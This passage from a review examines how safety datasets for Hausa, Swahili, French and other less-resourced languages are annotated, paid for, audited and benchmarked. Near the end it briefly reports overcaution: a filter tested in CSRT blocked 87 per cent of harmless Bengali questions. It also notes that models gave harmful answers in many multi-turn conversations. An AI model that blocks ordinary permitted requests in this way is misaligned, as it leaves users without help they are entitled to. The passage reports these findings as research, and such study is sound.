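Neither method significantly affected mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. People who saw blurred images tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why blurring did not help, although the experiment could not establish this.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the original images, and about half of this group said they wanted to judge accurately. The 110 people who chose blurred or greyscale images had just as many intrusive memories as those who chose the originals, and found them more distressing. They may already have been more sensitive to such images. Most of them still believed their choice had made the task easier to bear, much like the people who praised the softened Korean comments. Projects that ask annotators whether a tool helps could therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

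Some earlier research was more encouraging. In one study that Lewitzka and colleagues review, working moderators reported more positive feelings after two weeks of greyscale images than after two weeks of originals, but fewer after two weeks of blurred images. They knew how the images had been changed, so their expectations may have affected the result. In another study, people who could adjust the blur on each image felt better than those who saw the originals, so control over individual images may matter more than the blur itself.

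Judgements seemed to stay accurate. Participants gave the expected answer for an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 images that clearly broke the rules, depending on the format. However, the researchers had picked these images because people agreed about them in every format, and they excluded participants who got more than three wrong. The score also left out the ten debatable images, where blurring a wound or facial expression is most likely to matter.

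### Limits on exposure

Projects can also limit how much each annotator sees. Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *STEMTOX*, gave each of their annotators in India at most 50 memes a day. The time needed under such a limit is:

working days = posts × labels per post / (annotators × daily limit)

Suppose a project has 20,000 posts and three annotators, and needs three labels for each post. Every annotator has to read all 20,000 posts, which takes 400 working days, or 80 weeks. If each post gets only one label, the work takes about 133 days, but nobody can calculate kappa because no two annotators have labelled the same post.

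A daily limit spreads the reading over more days, but each annotator has still read 20,000 posts after 400 days. Collecting one label per post instead of three cuts the total reading by two-thirds.

The right limit on exposure is unknown. In Park and colleagues' experiment, mood fell by ten points among people who spent 18 minutes reading 100 original comments. Spence and DeMarco linked distress to daily but not weekly exposure, so reading 250 posts on one day a week might be easier to bear than reading 50 every day, but nobody has compared the two.

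A strict limit also leaves annotators with little paid work. At one minute per post, 50 posts take less than an hour. Unless the employer offers harmless tasks for the rest of the day, people who need a full income will have to look for work elsewhere.

### A defensible reason not to measure agreement

Onuoha and colleagues argue that protecting annotators can be a good reason not to measure agreement between them. Reading abuse is harmful, and a second label exposes another person to it. The researchers do not treat a missing agreement figure as negligence, but they ask dataset makers to state this reason openly.

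They also describe an unfair consequence for languages with few annotators. Each annotator already does a large share of the reading, which leaves less room for second labels, so these languages end up with the least verified data, for reasons that are "locally ethical and globally inequitable".

Their example is HOC, a collection of Hausa posts from X and Facebook. *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language* (Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse, 2023), which describes the collection, raises the ethics of exposing annotators to large amounts of offensive material, but gives a more specific reason for not collecting second labels. The data collection was part of a postgraduate project, and its ethical approval did not extend to "engaging annotators with extensive offensive content" without further measures, such as mental health support and clear guidelines for handling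 the material. The team plans to measure agreement between annotators in future work. This suggests that the obstacle was a lack of support for annotators, which money could provide, and not an objection to second labels.

Adam and colleagues instead checked some of their labels against an online survey of 101 people, and published the ratings for four posts. Nearly three-quarters of respondents called one post very abusive. They disagreed more about another, which 28 per cent called very abusive, 28 per cent somewhat abusive and 9 per cent not abusive.

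A single label would hide that division. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, a reflection on twenty years of making Arabic datasets, Zaghouani (2026) argues that such disagreement is information about how a community understands offence. A project that drops second labels to protect its annotators loses both this information and a check for mistakes.

The argument about unfairness is plausible, but Onuoha and colleagues' own audit gives it limited support. Two of the seven Hausa portions they examined report agreement for that language, as do three of the ten Swahili portions, but only one of the eight French portions does. HOC is the only dataset they name as omitting agreement to protect its annotators. Cost and habit may explain many other gaps.

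### Alternatives to a single label

A project does not have to choose between three labels on every post and one. The table compares several plans for the same 20,000 posts, again with a limit of 50 a day:

| Plan | Posts each annotator reads | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators, 3 labels per post | 20,000 | 400 |
| 3 annotators, 1 label per post | 6,667 | 133 |
| 3 annotators, 3 labels on a sample of 2,000 and 1 on the rest | 8,000 | 160 |
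| 12 annotators, 3 labels per post | 5,000 | 100 |
| Software removes 15,000 posts, then 3 annotators, 3 labels on the rest | 5,000 | 100 |

Checking a sample is the cheapest way to find out how far annotators agree. If two annotators had a kappa of 0.44, as in the example of the 100 posts, a sample of 2,000 would give an estimate accurate to within about 0.07, and a sample of 200 to within about 0.23. Tonneau and colleagues found about one hateful tweet in 345 in ordinary conversation. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 posts would contain only about six hateful ones, so the project would have to add posts that are more likely to be hateful and allow for this when it calculates agreement.

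A very small sample is weak evidence of a dataset's quality. Onuoha and colleagues describe a set of safety conversations in African languages for which one native speaker checked 20 translated pairs per language. Even if all 20 had been perfect, up to about 14 per cent of the other translations could plausibly have been faulty. A larger sample would narrow this range but not correct mistakes outside the sample. If every post has three labels, a majority can outvote one annotator's error.

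With a larger pool of annotators, a project can keep all three labels while each person reads less. Swain and colleagues had 12 annotators and 6,300 memes, so their first round of labelling needed about 32 working days per person at the maximum rate. However, the total reading stays the same, and a larger pool exposes more people to the material, all of whom the project has to find, train and support. For Hausa, which has over 100 million speakers, this is mainly a question of money and organisation. A language with a few thousand literate speakers may not have 12 suitable people willing to do the work.

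Software that removes harmless posts before annotation saves time, but it makes each day's work more unpleasant. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 posts are hateful, and the software keeps 5,000 posts, including 1,800 of the hateful ones. An annotator who reads 50 posts a day would see 18 hateful ones instead of five. To protect annotators, the daily limit would have to apply to hateful posts rather than all posts. Swain and colleagues' second round had a similar effect without software, because annotators received only the 4,854 memes classed as toxic in the first round.

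The software would also discard 200 hateful posts, probably those hardest to recognise. Adam and colleagues examined the errors of one of their best classifiers. It missed some strongly abusive Hausa posts and wrongly flagged a harmless one containing *kanwa*, the word for potash.

### The right to skip

Zaghouani recommends letting annotators opt out, setting daily limits and sharing difficult material across a team, but does not test how these measures affect the labels. One participant in Park and colleagues' experiment described something close to skipping. This person found it less stressful to leave the original wording hidden, often passed over harsh comments without looking at it, and revealed offensive wording only twice.

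If other annotators behave the same way, skipping could remove the worst material from a dataset. Suppose each annotator skips 40 per cent of the most severe posts. With one annotator per post, 40 per cent of those posts would have no label. With three annotators who skip independently, only 6.4 per cent would have none (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and about 65 per cent would still have at least two. The right to skip is therefore most damaging in projects that have already stopped collecting second labels to protect their annotators.

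Annotators may tend to skip the same posts. For example, three people from Marram might all avoid posts about ladder-borrowers. The project could give these posts to an outsider who is willing to label them, but the outsider might miss the insult.

Skipped posts are still useful if the project keeps them and records why annotators declined to label them. Developers can then count the skipped posts in each language and decide whether to look for more annotators. If the project deletes these posts, users of the dataset cannot tell that its most severe examples are missing.

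## Do higher pay and closer checking improve the labels?

A project that collects only one label per post, to protect its annotators or to save money, needs another way to check whether the labels are careful. It can test the annotators, reward good work, or both. Experiments suggest that an accuracy bonus alone changes little, and that clear instructions help more. Tests can identify careful annotators, but only with a correct answer key, which is hardest to produce in languages where few people are available to write one.

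### Paying for effort that nobody sees

A company that buys labels can't see how much thought went into each one. The label "neutral" looks the same whether the annotator read the post twice or clicked without reading it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the company) can't observe the effort of the agent (the annotator), so it has to base pay on a test result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck.

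Two papers led by Shang Liu of Imperial College London apply this model to people who choose between a chatbot's answers. The earlier paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), assumes that an annotator sees the contract, then chooses what share of the comparisons to consider properly and decides the rest by tossing a coin. The later paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), extends the model to other kinds of work, such as writing answers of varying quality.

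Both papers analyse a contract with a base payment and a fixed bonus for passing a test. They assume that annotators dislike uncertain income, and that each further improvement in quality is harder for them to make and worth less to the company than the last. Annotators can also turn the contract down if they have a better option elsewhere.

### A bonus for eight out of ten

Many tests use gold questions, items whose correct label the company already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Suppose that careful annotators label 90 per cent of items correctly and careless ones 70 per cent, and that a vendor pays a bonus for getting at least 8 of 10 gold questions right. Careful annotators will pass 93 per cent of the time, and careless ones 38 per cent. An annotator who cares only about average earnings will find careful work worthwhile if:

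bonus × (0.930 − 0.383) ≥ cost of effort

The bonus therefore has to be at least 1.83 times the cost of effort. If careful work on a batch takes four hours longer, and the annotator could earn $5 an hour elsewhere, the effort costs $20 and the bonus must be about $37. An annotator who dislikes uncertainty would want a larger bonus, since even careful annotators fail 7 per cent of the time.

A longer test reduces the role of luck. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 41, careful annotators pass 98 per cent of the time and careless ones 4 per cent. The bonus then needs to be only about 1.07 times the cost of effort, or $21.

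However, the example allows only two levels of care, and real annotators can be slightly less careful. When a long test makes careful annotators almost certain to pass, they can relax a little and probably still get the bonus. Their accuracy therefore falls towards the pass mark, where luck again affects who passes.

For this reason, longer tests only slowly bring the company closer to what it would gain if it could see effort directly. Under a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) when n, the number of items checked, is large. To halve the shortfall that remains with 100 gold questions, a company would need about 320. If annotators kept their effort fixed, the risk of misjudging them would fall much faster, at an exponential rate.

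Liu, Wang and colleagues find that paying in proportion to the share of checks passed works better in theory. The shortfall is then Θ(1/n), so 200 questions would be enough to halve it, and no other contract can improve on that rate. But Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a pass mark lets the company keep quality within a chosen distance of its target, which proportional pay does not guarantee.

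### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from their model. The correct answer should be certain, because if thoughtful people are evenly split, a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of low effort. A gold question should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't spot the test and be careful only there. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, since a very small set is easier to cheat on.

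To find suitable questions, the researchers used a reward model, which is a scoring model trained on preference ratings. They tried it on six collections of preference ratings and looked at the tenth of comparisons where its predictions had the highest confidence. In most of the collections, these predictions matched the recorded choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Experts can then remove any doubtful cases from this shortlist.

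They also tested gold questions on safety data, which is rare in this research. Ninety people on Prolific picked the safer of two answers to requests such as how to smuggle weapons across a border or bully a classmate anonymously. Each person judged nine pairs, two of them gold questions, and got a bonus worth half the base pay for answering both correctly. Half of the group saw gold questions that looked like all the others, while the rest saw ones containing an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

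| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the instructions. With only 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was also working for the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

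Testing on a larger scale takes a lot of labour. For *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), 711 people on the platform Figure Eight started labelling comments from software users. They first had to pass a page of ten test questions, and after that one item in ten was a test. The 555 who passed the checks contributed labels, and a third of them were from Venezuela. About a third of the more than 24,000 answers were trial data, not usable labels.

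### When the answer key is wrong

Gold questions are only as good as their answer key. In a less-resourced language, the person who writes the key may come from another region, or may be checking a machine translation. Suppose there are two possible labels, the key is right for only 80 per cent of the questions, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. A careful annotator then matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

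0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The same calculation for a careless annotator gives 0.62. The two annotators' expected scores are therefore 12 percentage points apart, compared with 20 points with a perfect key.

| Test | Careful annotators who pass | Careless annotators who pass | Smallest bonus if effort costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, pass mark 8, perfect key | 93% | 38% | $37 |
| 50 questions, pass mark 41, perfect key | 98% | 4% | $21 |
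| 10 questions, pass mark 8, key 80% right | 50% | 20% | $68 |
| 50 questions, pass mark 35, key 80% right | 79% | 15% | $31 |

With the short test and the faulty key, half of the careful annotators miss the bonus. If the vendor also removes everyone who fails, it loses that half. A longer test prevents much of this, even if the key has the same error rate.

More questions do not help when the answer key and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose someone who has never heard of Marram writes the key and marks the post about the ladder-borrower's shop as neutral. An annotator from Marram who calls it hateful loses a point, while an outsider who misses the insult gains one. With enough questions like this, the vendor would reward the annotators who know least about the language.

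The advice to choose questions with certain answers creates a related problem. If speakers from different regions disagree about a word, a cautious test designer will leave it out, so annotators can pass without knowing the word. Such a test measures attention but not local knowledge. A reward model trained mostly on English could make the problem worse, because it might be confidently wrong about the same words.

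A good answer key does not have to cost much. If three speakers each spend five minutes per question on 50 questions, the work takes 12.5 hours and costs $225 at $18 an hour. It is harder to find three qualified speakers who are not already annotators on the project.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Another option is to have an expert relabel some of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 items per annotator, because people were often almost evenly split between the two answers. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, the expert might have to redo a few hundred, and a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

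They propose showing annotators some items twice and counting how often they give the same answer. If annotators never change their minds about items they consider properly, and toss a coin for the rest, then:

chance of a match = ½ + ½ × share considered properly

An annotator who properly considers 90 per cent of the items will match 95 per cent of the time, and one who properly considers half will match 75 per cent of the time. In the researchers' simulations, this check generally outperformed the expert, especially on datasets where preferences were unclear.

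The method needs neither an expert nor a second annotator, which helps in a language with few speakers, but it can't detect consistent mistakes. An outsider who labels every post about ladder-borrowers neutral gets a perfect score. So does someone who marks everything as neutral without reading it, since the formula assumes that careless people answer at random. In ordinary text, where very few posts are hateful, that person would also be right nearly all the time. Projects would have to repeat posts that are likely to be hateful, so annotators would read some of the worst material twice.

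### Experiments with higher pay

Research on pay in online crowd work has produced mixed results. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of it. A 2015 study suggested that linking pay to performance increased engagement, but studies from 2011 and 2013 found no effect. Higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels either.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) reports a newer experiment with almost the same bonus as the example above. In it, 307 people looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user could enter without meeting a barrier. Half could earn £3 on top of a base rate of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. Their accuracy was 80.1 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for those not offered the bonus.

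The bonus gave annotators little reason to raise their accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent. That improvement increases their chance of passing the bonus test from about 62 to about 68 per cent, which is worth only about 17 pence on average. Annotators offered the bonus also spent 27 per cent longer on each image.

Better instructions made a much larger difference. Annotators who were told only that a wheelchair user had to be able to enter without help gave correct answers 74.9 per cent of the time. Those who got specific rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, were correct 85.6 per cent of the time. Laux and colleagues used the same rules to define the correct answers, so part of the improvement was inevitable. A safety project faces the same issue, because its guidelines also define what counts as hateful. The bonus had its clearest effect among people with the specific rules,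 who reached 86.7 per cent when they could earn it, so money seems to help more when annotators know what a good answer is.

Beck and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,784 Americans, who checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half were told that the most accurate 10 per cent would get £0.75 on top of their £1.95, but this made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per person offered it, and most people could not win it however careful they were. The difficulty of the task was probably another obstacle, since annotators caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. Similarly, a bonus cannot help annotators recognise a local insult they don't know.

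The most recent experiment separates the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who takes the job. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, recruited 3,030 people on Prolific to type out sentences for five minutes. Most could choose between 3 cents for each correct sentence and a fixed wage, which Herbst set at random between $1.20 and $21 an hour. Taking the fixed wage reduced the value of a person's correct output by 8.7 per cent of the average, as the principal-agent model would predict. Some people who had accepted a low wage got a surprise raise to $21 an hour just before starting, but it had no measurable effect on how much they produced.

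However, higher offers did attract better workers. Among people who ended up earning $21 an hour, those who had accepted an initial offer of $3 or less typed $4.62 worth of correct sentences per hour, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more typed $6.56 worth. The difference remained after Herbst controlled for age, employment and experience on the platform, so a vendor could not easily have screened for the better workers in advance.

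This suggests that a vendor that raised its Telugu rate from $7.50 to $15 might get better applicants, but not better work from its existing annotators. The evidence is indirect, since Herbst's participants chose between two ways of being paid for the same job, and typing is much simpler than judging hate speech. A higher rate can improve the applicant pool only if there are more qualified speakers to attract, which is likely for Telugu but less likely for a very small language.

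None of these experiments used a less-resourced language, and only the small one by Liu, Cai and colleagues used safety data. It is therefore still unknown whether better pay would improve Hausa or Quechua labels.

### Pay per item, time limits and removal

Some common ways of paying annotators reward careless work. If a vendor pays 12.5 cents per post, an annotator who spends a minute on each earns $7.50 an hour, and one who spends half a minute earns $15. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, warns that uniform pay per item is a problem when some items are harder. It recommends fair hourly rates based on how long the work takes.

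People produced more under pay per item in Herbst's study, but Herbst paid only for correct sentences, which software could count because the right text was known. A vendor buying hate speech labels can usually count only completed posts, so the result may not apply to that work.

Paying for speed is particularly risky if one label creates more work than another. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some annotators who rejected a figure also had to type in the right one. They rejected fewer figures than the other annotators, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy did not suffer. Misses may matter more in a safety dataset, because harmful examples are rare. If choosing "hateful" leads to further questions about the target and severity, annotators paid a fixed amount per post have a reason to choose "neutral".

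Time limits put similar pressure on hourly workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union's survey may attract people with complaints, but both problems would plausibly lower label quality. They could be worse in a language with several dialects, where an annotator may need to look up a word or ask a colleague.

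When a task takes longer than estimated, a project can raise the pay instead of holding annotators to the estimate. Researchers did this for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), aiming to pay annotators $12 an hour.

Removing people without explanation also weakens the incentive to be careful. If the vendor in the earlier example with 10 test questions and a perfect key suspends one annotator in five for reasons unrelated to quality, before paying them any bonus, careful work raises the chance of a bonus by about 44 percentage points instead of 55. The bonus then has to be a quarter larger to have the same effect. Annotators who never learn why they failed also can't correct their mistakes. The Outlier contributor in India who lost three days' earnings over an alleged breach of policy had little reason to think that more careful labelling would have helped.

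*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in research on how people make decisions with AI, cautions that big bonuses may not bring better work and that the measure of performance should match the purpose of the task.

### Rented accounts

Large pay gaps between countries encourage annotators to work under someone else's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp for accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. A resident of a rich country opens an account with genuine identity documents. Someone in a poorer country then does the work through a residential proxy, which makes their internet connection appear to come from a home in the account holder's country. The two split the earnings.

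To see how this works, AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40 per cent of the earnings. Six Kenyans got in touch. One called the offer "not bad", but said the Canadian whose account he used gave him 50 per cent. At Outlier's American base rate of $16.07, a 50 per cent share is $8.04, more than twice the $3.75 that Welo Data offered experienced linguists to check Swahili translations. A skilled Kenyan annotator can therefore have good reason to label English under a stranger's name instead of Swahili under their own.

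Rented accounts don't necessarily produce poor labels. The man with the Canadian account said that platforms suspended people mainly for poor work, so he had an incentive to be careful. Gold questions test whoever is using the account at the time, but a strong annotator could pass the entrance test and then hand the account to a weaker one. The developer also gets false information about whose judgement it has bought, and may get the opinion of someone in Nairobi when it wants to know what Canadians find offensive.

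The size of this market is unclear. One seller claimed to set up ten accounts a day, but sellers have reason to exaggerate. Another took $100 from the reporters and never delivered an account. Indian accounts attracted little interest because they pay badly, which suggests that impersonation is less of a problem in poorly paid languages. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and deactivates fraudulent accounts. A man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

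### Answers from chatbots

Annotators can also use a language model to do the work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from a language model. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may well have missed such answers. Nine of the researchers surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

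Detecting chatbot-written answers is largely guesswork. Among the 44 researchers, the most common clues were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64 per cent. Five had used detection software, but none of it is reliable. Most had taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste, and had still received chatbot-written answers. Seventeen had rejected submissions they suspected. Honest annotators with a formal writing style could lose their pay this way.

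Annotators who write prompts for a fixed fee have a strong incentive to cheat, because a chatbot can save nearly all of the 15 minutes a prompt might take to write by hand. If they use one, the buyer gets synthetic text in a dataset advertised as written by native speakers. Respondents in the study by Velutharambath and colleagues often observed that answers from language models were more alike and less representative of human opinion.

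Gold questions may not catch annotators who copy a chatbot's labels. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other. The 165 American crowd workers in the study agreed with those annotators less. So in English, someone who copies a good model's labels could score better than someone who does the work honestly.

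Copying from a model is likely to do more damage in a less-resourced language. If the model fails to recognise "ladder-borrower" as an insult, an annotator who relies on it will label the shop post as neutral, and the next model trained on the dataset will learn the same mistake. This can happen without cheating if the project shows annotators a model's suggestion. The 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shifted their labels towards the suggestions they saw.

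### Languages with no crowd

Tests, bonuses and removal work best when a vendor can choose from many strangers. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who together worked on more than 70 less-resourced languages. Respondents said fluent speakers were hard or impossible to find on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, so they turned to personal contacts and online communities. Some projects recruited people from the same broad region who did not speak the right variety of the language, and a bonus would not have helped them label more accurately.

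Giving a colleague or friend hidden test questions is awkward, and dismissing them is hard when nobody else is available. The principal-agent model may also describe these annotators less well, because sixty per cent of respondents wanted to build technology for their own language and so had a reason to be careful even when nobody was checking.

Projects can exhaust this goodwill. More than two-thirds of respondents had at least once not received proper credit, such as pay or authorship. Some were offered company merchandise for months of labour. Among those who had spent a day or more annotating without proper credit, 40 per cent described the experience negatively. Ousidhoum and colleagues did not measure whether these annotators produced worse labels, but some of the annotators may refuse to help again.

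## Which languages and harms have safety data?

Where fluent speakers are hard to recruit, a few projects can determine what safety data a language has. The projects in Hausa and Swahili have mostly covered hate speech and insults. Onuoha and colleagues found no native-authored data on self-harm or sexual content in either language.

### An audit of three languages

AI developers often report testing a model in a dozen or more languages. Onuoha and colleagues wanted to know how much data supports such a claim for any one language. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with few, some and many resources, and looked for datasets in at least one of the three that covered harmful content or attempts to make a model produce it.

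The search found 21 resources, one of which only retested existing prompts. Counting each language in a dataset separately gives 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

One person assessed each slice by filling in 31 fields, such as who wrote the text, who reviewed it and whether anyone can download it. The assessor compared the paper's methods section with the online description and, where possible, with the files. These checks caught several mistakes, including a dataset the team had recorded as covering Hausa when it did not. The assessor then graded six types of problem, including translated text and restricted access, as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

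The team discussed doubtful cases, but no second person graded the slices independently, so readers can't tell how often someone else would have chosen "moderate" instead of "severe". Onuoha and colleagues admit this is awkward, since they check other people's datasets for missing agreement figures. They published their reasons for every grade, so anyone can check them.

The audit is also incomplete. The team followed citations instead of searching systematically, and thinks it probably missed some Hausa and Swahili data. The audit does not list AfriGuard, which covers ten African languages.

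### Native-authored data by type of harm

To compare datasets with different labels, Onuoha and colleagues sorted the labels into six harms. The table shows the best type of data they found for each:

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native-authored | Native-authored | Native-authored |
| Harassment | Native-authored | Native-authored | Native-authored |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated | Native-authored |
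| Extremism | None | Native-authored, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Transcreated | Native-authored |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native-authored | Translated |

French and Swahili each have native-authored data on four of the six harms, and Hausa has data of this kind on two. Onuoha and colleagues consider self-harm and sexual content the most urgent gaps, because people often refer to both indirectly. A Hausa speaker thinking about suicide may use an expression that no translator of English prompts would think of.

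The totals depend heavily on individual datasets. All the native-authored French data on self-harm and sexual content comes from one collection, Aya Red-teaming, which has about 900 French prompts. Without it, French would have native-authored data on no more harms than Hausa. Swahili's misinformation data comes from PolitiKweli, a collection of political tweets, of which 6,345 mix Swahili with English and only 211 are purely in Swahili. Many Kenyans mix the two languages when they write, so the tweets are realistic, but they are of little use for testing how a model handles misinformation in Swahili alone.

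The table leaves out safety data on harms outside its six categories, such as violence against a particular person. A researcher wrote 14 Hausa prompts about this harm for a test called LSR, and models refused about 40 per cent of them, compared with about 90 per cent of the English versions.

A language can also have native-authored data on a harm but very little of it. AfriHate contains about 75,000 posts in 15 languages, but Mustafa and Wu point out that some of these languages have fewer than 200 hateful posts.

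Almost all the native-authored African data consists of single posts or prompts. The audit found no native-authored multi-turn safety conversations in Hausa or Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues connect this with a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, in which current models mostly resisted single harmful requests in African languages but gave harmful answers in 42 to 71 per cent of longer conversations. However, longer conversations were about as effective at drawing harmful answers in English, which has far more safety data, so a shortage of Hausa and Swahili conversations can't be the main reason for this weakness.

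### Missing files and repeated tweets

Some datasets contain less than their papers describe. The *TukaBench* paper reports 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were online at the time of the audit because the team had not uploaded two of the components. NaijaOffens is supposed to contain 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder listed for them does not exist. HOC, the collection of Hausa posts from X and Facebook, is available only on request, and no version of its paper gives the number of posts.

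The audit still counts NaijaOffens as one of its seven Hausa slices. Removing it would not change the table, because AfriHate and HOC cover the same harms, but a developer training a filter would have less data than the list suggests.

Onuoha and colleagues found this mismatch between paper and release only in Hausa. It is easy to miss because the paper and the web page both exist, and a reader has to open the files and count to notice it.

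In Swahili the main problem is repetition. Four datasets draw on an overlapping pool of tweets:

| Dataset | Swahili or Swahili-English items | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| AfriSenti | 2,401 | Tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral in mood |
| PolitiKweli | 6,556 | Tweets labelled as fact or misinformation |
| AfriHate | 21,092 | Relabels AfriSenti's negative tweets, PolitiKweli and an older Kenyan hate speech collection |
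| Political hate speech set by Onyango and colleagues | 101,014 | Merges AfriSenti, PolitiKweli and the same older collection |

The second column adds up to about 131,000 items, but the number of distinct tweets is far smaller. The same PolitiKweli tweet can appear in three of the four datasets, each time with a different kind of label. A developer who trains a model on AfriHate and tests it on PolitiKweli may be testing it on tweets that were in its training data.

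Reusing tweets makes sense for a team with little money, particularly now that X restricts access to new posts. Comparing the labels one tweet received in different projects could also show how far annotators' judgements depend on the categories available. But each round of relabelling exposes more annotators to abusive posts without adding new text in the language.

Several French test sets translate prompts from the same English collections, so similar results on two of them are weaker confirmation than they appear.

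### A review of 37 benchmarks

Mustafa and Wu looked at many more languages but in less detail. Their review covers 37 benchmarks, or standard test sets, from 2019 to 2026. Twenty-seven test safety, and the other ten test capabilities such as reasoning and answering questions. The review is not entirely independent of the audit, because Mustafa mentored the audit team.

Only eight of the 37 benchmarks are fully native-authored. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two are fully synthetic, and the rest combine methods. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on less-resourced languages, compared with nine of the ten capability benchmarks.

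Mustafa and Wu conclude that collecting native data in these languages is better established in capability testing, but their own scores don't support this very well. On a scale from 0 to 2 for native data, the capability benchmarks average 0.90 and the safety benchmarks 1.07. The figure of nine out of ten can't represent capability testing in general, because the capability benchmarks are a small group included for comparison, mostly from Africa, India and Latin America. The figure of seven out of 27 is more informative, because Mustafa and Wu chose safety benchmarks whether or not those benchmarks concentrated on less-resourced languages.

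The scoring was only moderately reliable. Mustafa scored every benchmark on nine aspects, and Wu rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the first scores. They gave the same score in 51 per cent of cases and were within one point in 92 per cent, which is easy to achieve on a three-point scale. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.43 overall but only 0.21 for native data. Mustafa and Wu then settled their disagreements, sharpened the definitions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks, but they did not report a new agreement figure.

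By their account, Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing from safety testing. Lemofouet and colleagues likewise found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. New datasets can quickly make such a list outdated. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) mentions a safety benchmark for Kazakh, a Central Asian language, and introduces one for Albanian.

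### Varieties of a language and local harms

A benchmark may cover a language without covering the way people usually write it. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review by Mustafa and Wu don't account for dialects or for mixing languages. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, found that models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were in colloquial language or Javanese. None of the Hausa data in the audit uses Ajami, the Arabic-derived script in which some people write the language.

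Some harms don't fit a standard list. IndoSafety has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding principles. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed to a test of AI agents in Swahili, which Onuoha and colleagues left out of their table of harms because it deals with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A report that a national institute had tested safety in Swahili would be true, but the test didn't cover hate speech or self-harm.

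Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure how often harmless messages are wrongly blocked. One of these, CSRT, tested a type of filter that treats unusual-looking text as a likely attack, and the filter blocked 87 per cent of harmless questions in Bengali. The same filter would have looked very safe on a benchmark that counted only harmful answers.

Generating data with software can give a language much more even coverage. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used language models to produce more than 4,000 examples in each of 12 European languages. Each example pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt. Their test set has 100 prompts per language for each of 14 harms, so Latvian has as many as English. The Latvian prompts may still not resemble what a Latvian would write, but no native-authored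 collection in the audit is as balanced.

### What AI developers test

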